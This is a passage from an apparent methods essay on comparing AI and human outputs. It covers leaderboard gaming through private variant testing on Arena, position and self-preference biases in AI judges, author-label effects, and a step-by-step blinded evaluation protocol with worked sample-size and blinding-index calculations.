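Meta had also been testing many unreleased models on the site. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed data on about two million battles and found 27 private variants from Meta before the release of Llama 4, and 16 more on a separate image leaderboard. Google had ten private variants. A developer could test several variants under false names, compare their scores and publish only the best.

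Choosing the highest score introduces a bias even if the variants are identical, because each score is partly luck. In the notation of Singh and colleagues, if β̂₁ to β̂ₙ are the measured skills of n variants, then the expected value of the largest is greater than the expected value of any one of them:

E[max(β̂₁, …, β̂ₙ)] > E[β̂ₖ]

To show this on the real site, the team submitted two identical copies of one of its own models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

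LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the difference between the two identical copies' scores was ordinary noise, because their confidence intervals overlapped. That is true, but a developer who picks the best of many scores exploits that noise. Each copy's margin of error was about 21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11. By luck alone, the best of 27 such scores would on average be about two standard errors, or roughly 20 points, too high.

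The two sides also disagreed about the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues give inconsistent figures. They report in their summary of findings that testing 10 variants adds about 100 points in a simulation, but in the main text that 20 variants add about 50. LMArena pointed out that the simulated gain depends on how much the variants differ, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It calculated that the best of 50 tests with 3,000 votes each would gain about 11 points. More votes make each score more precise and leave less luck to exploit, so this figure is compatible with the 20 points above.

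The part of the gain that comes from luck also fades as new votes come in after the model is public. If Arena weighted old and new votes equally, 3,000 new votes would halve an 11-point bias. A gain from real differences between the variants would remain, and LMArena sees nothing wrong with that, since it thinks a good test should help developers find their best model. Singh and colleagues worry that developers find the model that best suits Arena's voters, which may not be their best model. More votes can't settle this disagreement, because it is again about style.

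Singh and colleagues' second complaint was about data. Developers receive the requests that users send to their models, which are useful for training. The team estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all the data, partly because the site showed their models more often. A single model from either company appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, while a model from the start-up Reka appeared in at most 3.3%. In an experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70% increased its win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult questions, from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that an AI judge marks Arena-Hard, so the result doesn't show that human voters would respond the same way.

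LMArena also objected, less convincingly, that the paper counted open models as only 8.8% of the leaderboard when the true figure was 40.9%. But Singh and colleagues reported that 8.9% of the data went to fully open-source models and another 29.7% to models that people can download but whose makers don't release everything used to make them. The total, 38.6%, is close to LMArena's figure.

Both sides had a commercial interest in the dispute. Several of the paper's authors worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the site. LMArena was turning from a university project into a company, which has since announced $100 million in funding and plans to sell services to the developers whose models it ranks. LMArena also denied favouring anyone. It said that its rules on private testing had been public since March 2024 and that Cohere itself had tested nine models before release. Singh and colleagues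 had found no private tests by academic labs and suspected that only some developers knew such tests were possible.

Arena has changed several of its practices since then. It began a public log of changes in July 2025. It also keeps a public list of retired models, after Singh and colleagues had found that 205 models had quietly dropped out of battles when only 47 were officially listed. Since September 2025, it has marked a privately tested model's score as "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the released version. It also removes votes from users with statistically unusual voting patterns. A developer that launches a model on Arena before releasing it elsewhere must now confirm in writing that the two versions are identical, which would have ruled out the Llama 4 substitution in that situation.

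But Singh and colleagues mainly recommended publishing every score, including those of private variants, and limiting each developer to about three variants at a time. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), developers can still test several variants, with no fixed limit, and Arena shares those results only with the developer. Arena has made the advantage from luck more visible and shorter-lived, but developers can still choose the variant that voters like best.

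### Which answer comes first

Arena found an order effect in its own votes in 2026. It had started to interrupt 10% of ordinary conversations with a battle between two randomly chosen models. In these battles, voters favoured the answer on the left. They also favoured models from the same company as the model they had been talking to, perhaps because the new answer matched the style of the conversation. Arena added a term to its equation for each bias to keep it from distorting the model scores. Arena's changelog does not give the size of either effect.

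AI judges can have much stronger order effects. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues gave AI judges each pair of answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases. It chose whichever answer came first in 30% and whichever came second in 5%. An early version of Claude chose the first answer 75% of the time. The test was deliberately hard, because both answers in each pair came from the same model and were often about equally good. Newer judges may well do better, but a researcher can easily check by running every comparison in both orders.

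Random placement stops an order effect from favouring either model on average, but the effect still makes the better model's lead look smaller. Suppose 30% of verdicts go to the answer on the left regardless of quality, and the better model would win 70% of the rest. With random placement, it wins half of the first group and 70% of the second, so its overall win rate is 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 70%, or 64%, instead of the 70% it would get without the order effect.

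Showing a judge the same two answers in both orders reveals which verdicts depend on position. Zheng and colleagues counted a win only if an answer won both times, and called everything else a tie. This works for an AI judge, which has no memory of the first comparison unless someone provides it. A human judge would remember, so researchers usually counterbalance the order between judges. Some verdicts will also change between runs by chance, so measuring the order effect requires repeating some comparisons in the same order.

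Swapping the order of two answers does not remove biases toward features of the answers themselves. A judge who likes long answers will choose the longer one in either position, and so will appear consistent.

### Human judges who use AI

People who are paid to judge chatbot answers can save time by asking another chatbot which to choose, a motive that Arena's unpaid voters mostly lack. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West paid 44 crowd workers to summarise medical abstracts for their 2023 paper *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, and estimated from keystrokes and the text that 33% to 46% had used a language model. Writing a summary is more tedious than choosing between two answers, so we can't infer from these figures how many people use AI for ratings.

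Later evidence comes mainly from surveys. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (2025), Zhang, Xu and Alvero found that about a third of participants on Prolific admitted to having used AI for open-ended questions. In *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (2025), Westwood built an AI agent that completes surveys by itself and passed 99.8% of attention checks, which are questions meant to catch careless participants. This result shows that AI can complete surveys this way but doesn't measure how often it happens. The most direct evidence about judges comes from the machine learning conference where 22.5% of reviewers who were banned from using language models admitted to having used one.

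Contamination matters most when AI and human judges disagree. Human reviewers of the physics research plans scored AI and human plans equally, while two AI models scored the AI's plans almost a point higher out of 5. If 22.5% of the human reviewers had submitted an AI's scores as their own, the AI's plans would have led by about 0.2 points. That lead is as large as some of the label effects that researchers work hard to avoid, and no one could detect the contamination from the scores alone.

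One precaution is to ask judges for a written reason and run it through detection software. The fiction study that compared MFA-trained and general readers also screened its raters. A written reason makes cheating more work, and pasted text is often easy to recognise. But no detector will catch a judge who asks a chatbot for the verdict and writes the reason unaided. Screening probably also removes some judges who reached an honest verdict and used AI only to tidy up their English, and the researcher can't easily tell how many of the removed judges were honest and how many cheated.

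### AI judges and related models

Researchers also use AI judges openly, because they are fast and cheap. They can reproduce human rankings quite well. Arena-Hard's ranking has a 96.7% correlation with Arena's own ranking for hard prompts, according to *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025). But a ranking can look right overall and still put one or two models several places too high. Judges that agree with voters also share their weaknesses. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2025) found that AI judges' preferences did not correlate with concrete measures of qualities such as safety and knowledge.

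An AI judge may also favour its own work. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, asked models to pick out their own summaries from pairs. GPT-4 was right 73.5% of the time. Models trained to recognise their own text better also favoured it more strongly, which suggests that recognition contributes to the preference.

An AI judge that prefers its own work is not necessarily biased, because it may be the strongest model and have written the best summary. To separate bias from a difference in quality, a researcher needs an independent standard, such as human ratings or questions with known answers. The bias is the preference that remains among answers that are equally good by that standard.

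Li and colleagues studied a less obvious version of the problem, which they call preference leakage. Developers often train new models on text written by an existing one. If the existing model or a close relative later acts as the judge, it may favour the new model because the new model learned to write in a similar way. Li and colleagues distinguish three relationships between the judge and the model that wrote the training text: the two may be the same model, one may have been developed from the other, or both may belong to the same family, such as different versions of GPT.

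The researchers tested the closest relationship, in which the judge had also written the answers used for training. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained separate copies of two smaller models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the copies against each other in pairs. If only quality mattered, a copy trained on GPT-4o's answers should do as well with Gemini as the judge as with GPT-4o.

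The preference leakage score measures how far judges favour their own "students". Each student has two win rates, one under its own teacher and one under the other student's teacher. The bias is the percentage by which the win rate under its own teacher exceeds the average of the two. If a student wins 60% under its own teacher and 40% under the other, the average is 50% and the bias is (60 − 50) ÷ 50, or 20%. The score is the mean of the biases for the two students in a pair. The table gives averages over two sets of test questions.

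| Teachers, who also judged | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The highest score, 27.9%, would arise if each student won 64% of the time under its own teacher and 36% under the other, which is enough to reverse a result. Li and colleagues conclude that the bias exists for most pairs of models, but every large score involves Gemini. GPT-4o and Llama hardly favoured their own students over each other's. Perhaps these two models write in similar ways, so their students resemble each other too. In that case, a judge from a different company is not always independent.

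The bias was greater for smaller student models, which Li and colleagues think may learn superficial features such as format most readily. It also grew with the share of the training text that came from the judge. The judges were poor at recognising their students' work, so recognition can't be the main cause. A judge may favour text that resembles what it would have written. The bias was strongest on subjective questions, where researchers most need AI judges.

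Developers rarely disclose where their training text came from, so outsiders often can't tell whether a judge is related to the model it is judging. A panel of judges from several companies, like the one that marks GDPval-AA, dilutes a preference that only one judge has, but not a preference for AI prose that they all share. The shared preference matters more when the comparison includes human work.

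### AI judges and author labels

AI judges also react to what they are told about authorship. Haverals and Martin had 13 AI models and a group of human participants compare the same literary pastiches. The table shows how often each group chose GPT-4's passage over the human-written one.

| Labels | People | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| True | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |
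| Difference between swapped and true | 13.7 points | 34.3 points |

The AI models reacted to the labels about 2.5 times as strongly as people did. Without labels, they showed no preference, but with true labels they chose the human passage about 70% of the time. Their reaction was about as strong even when the labels described the AI as award-winning.

In a second experiment, 14 models judged passages written by all 14 models under each type of label. Their bias towards passages labelled as human-written was 25.8 points. Haverals and Martin suggest that the models absorbed this bias from human writing and from the human preferences used to train them. They finished the first experiment's human and AI comparisons by mid-2025, so newer models may react differently.

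Hiding the labels works less well for an AI judge than for most people, because the newest models can usually recognise AI writing. An AI judge that treats its own recognition like a label may mark AI work down, as the AI judges did in Haverals and Martin's study, while one that favours what is familiar may mark the same work up, as the AI reviewers of the physics plans apparently did. These two biases may not cancel out, so a researcher who uses an AI judge to compare AI and human work needs human verdicts on a sample of the same pairs to find out which bias is stronger.

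## A protocol for comparing AI and human outputs

Under most existing standards, researchers are asked to report whether they blinded their judges, but not whether the blinding worked. CHART, a checklist for studies of chatbots that give health advice, is the closest to the studies discussed so far. In *Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies*, Huo, Collins and colleagues (2025) ask researchers to state how many evaluators they used, who the evaluators were, whether they knew which chatbot they were judging and how the team chose its sample size. Researchers could satisfy the item on blinding by reporting that they didn't use it. To show that blinding was effective, CHART's developers suggest checking whether evaluators agree with each other, or giving them deliberately better and worse answers. But evaluators who recognised every AI answer could pass both checks.

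CHART does not cover randomised trials, which fall under CONSORT. Sackett expected CONSORT to drop its checklist item on testing blinding. The 2010 version did, and the 30-item *CONSORT 2025 statement* that replaced it has not restored the item. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* gives the familiar reason that participants may guess their treatment from how it turned out. Authors still have to say whom they blinded and how, and calling a trial "double blind" is not enough. A survey of trialists from 200 trials described as double blind found 18 different combinations of people who had actually been kept unaware.

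CONSORT's AI extension, *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020), added 14 items about matters such as the AI's version, inputs and errors, but none about blinding. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) applies to medical studies of language models more broadly. Its item on subjective assessment covers the assessors' qualifications, instructions, demographics and level of agreement, but not whether they could guess the source.

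*The Alberta Quality Assessment Tool* is the exception, because its criteria include evidence that the blinding was effective. It is designed for rating the risk of bias in finished studies, and its developers have tried it on only 16. They also say it would need adapting for use outside medicine. In AI research more generally, Wei, Paskov and colleagues call for better human baselines, but their call concerns the people whose performance is compared with the AI's, not the judges.

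### The steps in order

This protocol returns to the housing charity that wants to compare its chatbot with its advisers.

1. State the question. Whether the chatbot's answers are better is a question about the output effect, so the judges should not know the source. Whether tenants would trust the same answers less if they knew is about the label effect, and needs false labels as well as true ones. Whether tenants would be better off is about a real-world effect, and needs a trial with tenants. This step costs nothing except the freedom to choose the most flattering question afterwards.

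2. Choose and pay a fair human comparator. The advisers should have the time, information and tools that they have at work, and a bonus for good answers. *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* banned its human writers from using language models, which is right for a comparison with unaided people. If the charity's advisers already use AI, the fair comparison may be with advisers who use it. The charity should also take the chatbot's first answer to each question, because choosing the best of several would flatter it. At 20 minutes each, 120 human answers take 40 hours.

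3. Match length and format, or measure them. Both sides can follow the same template and word limit, and an editor who doesn't know the source can remove any remaining tells. This makes the source harder to guess, but the judges no longer see what a tenant would receive. The alternative is to leave the answers alone, record their length and layout, and adjust for these statistically, as Arena does. That is cheaper but can't separate padding from useful detail.

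4. Recruit independent judges and record their experience with AI. Nobody who wrote the answers, built the chatbot or will be an author of the study should judge. The judges should also suit the quality they are rating. The Alberta tool's developers point out that a physician may not judge empathy as a patient would, and that patients lack the expertise to judge accuracy. The charity could therefore ask housing lawyers about accuracy and tenants about clarity, at the price of recruiting two panels. It should ask how often the judges edit AI text, since practised readers recognise it best, but only after the ratings, because the question would reveal that AI is involved.

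5. Decide whether to mention AI, and debrief the judges. Judges who haven't heard about AI are less likely to look for it. *Recommendations for Designing, Conducting, and Reporting Feeding Trials in Nutrition Research* makes a similar point about diet trials, where hiding the study's purpose may limit the effect of expectations even if participants correctly guess their treatment. "You will rate answers from several sources" is true and reveals little. Afterwards, the team should explain what it left out and let judges withdraw their data. Some may do so, and those who have been told are less useful for the next study.

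6. Randomise the order separately for each judge. This stops an order effect from favouring the same answers every time. Each judge should also see only one answer to any question, so that recognising the chatbot's answer doesn't give away the adviser's. The cost is a larger panel, because judges notice small differences more easily when they see both answers.

7. Collect every rating before any guess about the source. Otherwise judges will be looking for AI as they rate, as the poetry readers were. At the end, the team can show each judge some of the answers again and ask who wrote them, how sure the judge is and why. The nutrition guidance describes a five-point scale that runs from strong belief in one option to strong belief in the other, with "do not know" in the middle. Late guesses may overstate how much judges recognised at the start, since by then they have read dozens of answers.

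8. Screen for AI use. Supervised sessions are the surest method but also the most expensive. Otherwise the team can block pasting, ask for brief written reasons and include an anonymous question about AI use with no penalty for admitting it. Planting a few answers with an obvious legal error will catch careless judges, but not those who use a chatbot, because the chatbot may spot the error too. Any screening will exclude some honest people, so the team should report the result with and without them.

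9. Add a swapped-label arm. A second group of judges rates the same answers with randomly assigned labels, half of them false. This shows how much a label is worth to these judges on this task, so the researcher need not borrow a figure from a study of poems or medical advice. It roughly doubles the number of judges and requires deception.

10. Preregister the analysis. Before collecting data, the team publishes its main outcome, sample size, rules for excluding judges and plans for the source guesses. It can't then choose whichever analysis gives the best headline. This takes a few days, and the team can still try other analyses if it labels them as exploratory.

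11. Follow up with an outcome that does not depend on taste. A lawyer can check whether each answer gives the correct notice period. Better still, the charity can randomly assign real tenants to the chatbot or an adviser and count how many file their appeals on time. This may take months, and the outcome depends on much besides the advice, so the trial will need many tenants.

If money is short, the swapped-label arm is the first thing to cut. Collecting judges' guesses about the source of each output costs little, and without them a reader can't tell what kind of comparison the study made.

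### A planned study with numbers

Suppose the charity wants to detect a half-point lead for either side on a scale from 1 to 10. The measured lead is uncertain because the chatbot does better on some questions than on others, because some judges like its answers more than others do, and because any single rating contains some noise. If each source receives half the ratings,

variance of the lead = Q² ÷ questions + J² ÷ judges + 4E² ÷ ratings

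Here Q is the standard deviation of the chatbot's true lead across questions, J is the standard deviation of that lead across judges, and E is the standard deviation of the noise in one rating. Suppose a pilot study gives Q = 1.5, J = 0.6 and E = 1.5. To have an 80% chance of detecting a half-point lead at the usual 5% significance level, the study needs a standard error (the square root of the variance) of no more than 0.5 ÷ 2.8, or about 0.18.

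The original plan of fifty questions can't achieve this. The first term alone would be 2.25 ÷ 50, or 0.045, so the standard error would be at least 0.21 however many lawyers take part. With 120 questions and 40 lawyers who each rate 60 answers, the three terms are about 0.019, 0.009 and 0.004, and the standard error is 0.18. Each of the 240 answers then receives ten ratings. Ignoring the first two terms would give a standard error of 0.06, a third of the correct value.

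Another 40 lawyers rate the same answers with randomly assigned labels. Each answer appears under both labels, so differences between questions largely cancel out. If J is also 0.6 for reactions to the label, the standard error is 0.11 and the study can detect a label effect of about 0.3 points. At three minutes per answer, the two groups need 240 hours of lawyers' time in total.

After rating, each lawyer in the unlabelled group sees ten answers again, five from each source, and guesses who wrote them. That gives 200 guesses about the chatbot's answers. Suppose 112 are right, 68 are wrong and 20 are "don't know". The blinding index is 0.22. If every guess were independent, its standard error would be

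√((share right + share wrong − index²) ÷ guesses) = √((0.56 + 0.34 − 0.05) ÷ 200) = 0.065

A lawyer who recognises one chatbot answer will probably recognise the next, so guesses by the same judge are not independent. The usual correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of guesses per judge and ρ is the correlation between guesses by the same judge. With m = 5 and ρ = 0.25, the variance doubles, the standard error becomes 0.09, and the 95% confidence interval for the index runs from 0.04 to 0.40. The blinding may have been nearly perfect or quite poor, and the report should include this uncertainty. A full analysis would also allow for some answers being easier to recognise than others.

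Suppose the chatbot leads by 0.6 points (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.95) and the second group shows that a human label adds 0.4 points. Each source has its own blinding index, and the table gives three possible values for the average of the two. To estimate the lead under perfect blinding, the researcher multiplies the label effect by that average and adds the result to the observed lead.

| Average blinding index | Estimated lead under perfect blinding | Suitable wording |
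|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.61 | Lawyers rated the chatbot's answers higher and, as a group, could not identify the source. |
| 0.90 | 0.96 | Lawyers rated the chatbot's answers higher although they nearly always recognised them. The comparison was not effectively blind. |
| −0.50 | 0.40 | Lawyers rated the chatbot's answers higher but usually mistook them for advisers' work, which may explain a third of the lead. |

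An index near 1 is more troublesome if the chatbot loses. If the chatbot trailed by 0.3 points with an index of 0.90, the same adjustment would give it a lead of 0.06, and the charity could not conclude that its advisers wrote better answers. These adjustments are rough, because they assume that a guess affects ratings as much as a label would and that the judge guessed before choosing a rating. The unadjusted lead should remain the main result.

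### Why not drop the judges who guessed right

Removing the correct guessers after finding a high index, and analysing everyone else, can give badly misleading results, as a fertility study shows. *Evaluating blinding in trials of endometrial scratching* (Lensen, Afroz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed women in two trials of a procedure that scrapes the lining of the womb, which some doctors had hoped would help couples conceive. The trials compared it with a sham procedure and found no evidence that it affected whether women became pregnant. After learning whether they were pregnant, one group of 136 women guessed which procedure they had received. The percentages below come from the study's counts.

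| Women included | Pregnant after scratching | Pregnant after the sham |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 9 of 66 (14%) | 8 of 70 (11%) |
| Correct guessers removed | 0 of 28 (0%) | 7 of 31 (23%) |
| Correct guessers only | 9 of 38 (24%) | 1 of 39 (3%) |

Removing the women who guessed correctly makes an apparently useless procedure seem to prevent pregnancy, and keeping only those women makes it seem highly effective. The numbers are small, but this clearly happens because women who became pregnant tended to assume they had received the real procedure, so selecting women by their guesses also selected them by outcome.

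The same thing could happen to the charity. If the lawyers assume that the better answers come from the chatbot, they will guess correctly on its good answers and on the advisers' poor ones. Removing the ratings that came with correct guesses would shrink a real lead for the chatbot, and might reverse it. The analysis should therefore include all the judges. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* likewise favours analysing all randomised participants in the groups they were assigned to.

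Medical researchers often recommend asking patients to guess which treatment they received before they know the outcome. Lensen and colleagues tested this by randomly assigning women to guess early or late. In the scratching group, the blinding index was 0.60 for early guesses and 0.41 for late ones, though the confidence intervals overlapped. Of the women who guessed at both times, 75% gave the same answer. Judges of written work can't be asked at a comparable early stage, because they see an answer's style and quality at the same time.

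The reasons people give for their guesses are more useful. Among the women who correctly guessed that they had been scratched and gave a reason, 64% mentioned pain. Pain was a tell, because the procedure hurt more than the sham but did not affect the chance of pregnancy. Two people who don't know the true sources can sort the lawyers' reasons into tells, such as bullet points, and signs of quality, such as a correct notice period. The sorting is imperfect because the lawyers may not know what prompted their guesses, or may invent a respectable reason.

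### Choices that researchers dispute

Critics and defenders of Arena's rankings have disputed whether removing style also removes quality. For the charity, the answer depends largely on whether its advisers could easily copy the feature being removed. They could easily copy a chatbot's layout, but would find it hard to stay patient through the fortieth question of the day. A well-funded study can have one group of judges rate the original answers and another rate the edited ones. The change in the chatbot's lead then estimates how much presentation contributed, provided someone has checked that the editing did not alter the advice.

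Researchers also disagree about whether to blind a comparison when users will know that the product is an AI. In medicine, *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* acknowledges that blinding patients makes a trial of everyday treatment less realistic, since patients normally know what they are taking. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* adds that blinding is expensive and makes recruitment harder. On this view, the charity should tell tenants they are talking to a chatbot and see how they get on.

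The argument for blinding is that the charity needs to know why a chatbot does badly. If the answers are poor, the charity needs a better chatbot, but if tenants dislike the idea of using one, better answers may not help. Attitudes to AI may also change within a few years, which would quickly date any result that depends on them. The charity can combine blinded and unblinded judgments in the trial by telling tenants what they are using but not telling the person who checks whether each appeal is correct.

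Knowing which group they are in can change people's behaviour as well as their opinions. Lensen and colleagues report that in open trials of scratching the womb lining before fertility treatment, 8 of 674 women in the control groups had the procedure done privately. Tenants who know they have been assigned to a chatbot may also telephone an adviser, which would make the two groups' results more alike. The charity should record these calls and still count those tenants in the chatbot group.

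The hardest dispute is about deceptive labels. Defenders can say that honest labels can't separate the label effect from the output effect, and that the lie is brief and researchers correct it afterwards. Critics reply that the judges did not agree to be misled, and that people deceived once may distrust researchers next time. Experimental economists generally forbid deception for this second reason. Psychologists' ethics codes usually allow it if no honest design would answer the question and participants learn the truth afterwards. Deception can also fail to convince people, as it did for about a third of those whom Ballot and colleagues told that a chatbot was human.

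Honest alternatives measure something slightly different. The charity could show true labels to some judges and none to others, which would show how disclosure changes the ratings but not whether the chatbot would be rated higher under a human name. It could also warn judges that some labels are false, though they might then ignore all the labels.

A false label such as "written by an adviser" seems acceptable for a panel of lawyers rating sample answers if an ethics board approves it and the lawyers can withdraw their ratings after the debriefing. Naming a real adviser who didn't write the advice is harder to defend, because it risks that person's reputation. A trial with real tenants should not use false labels, because tenants may decide how far to rely on the advice, or whether to get a second opinion, based on who they think wrote it.
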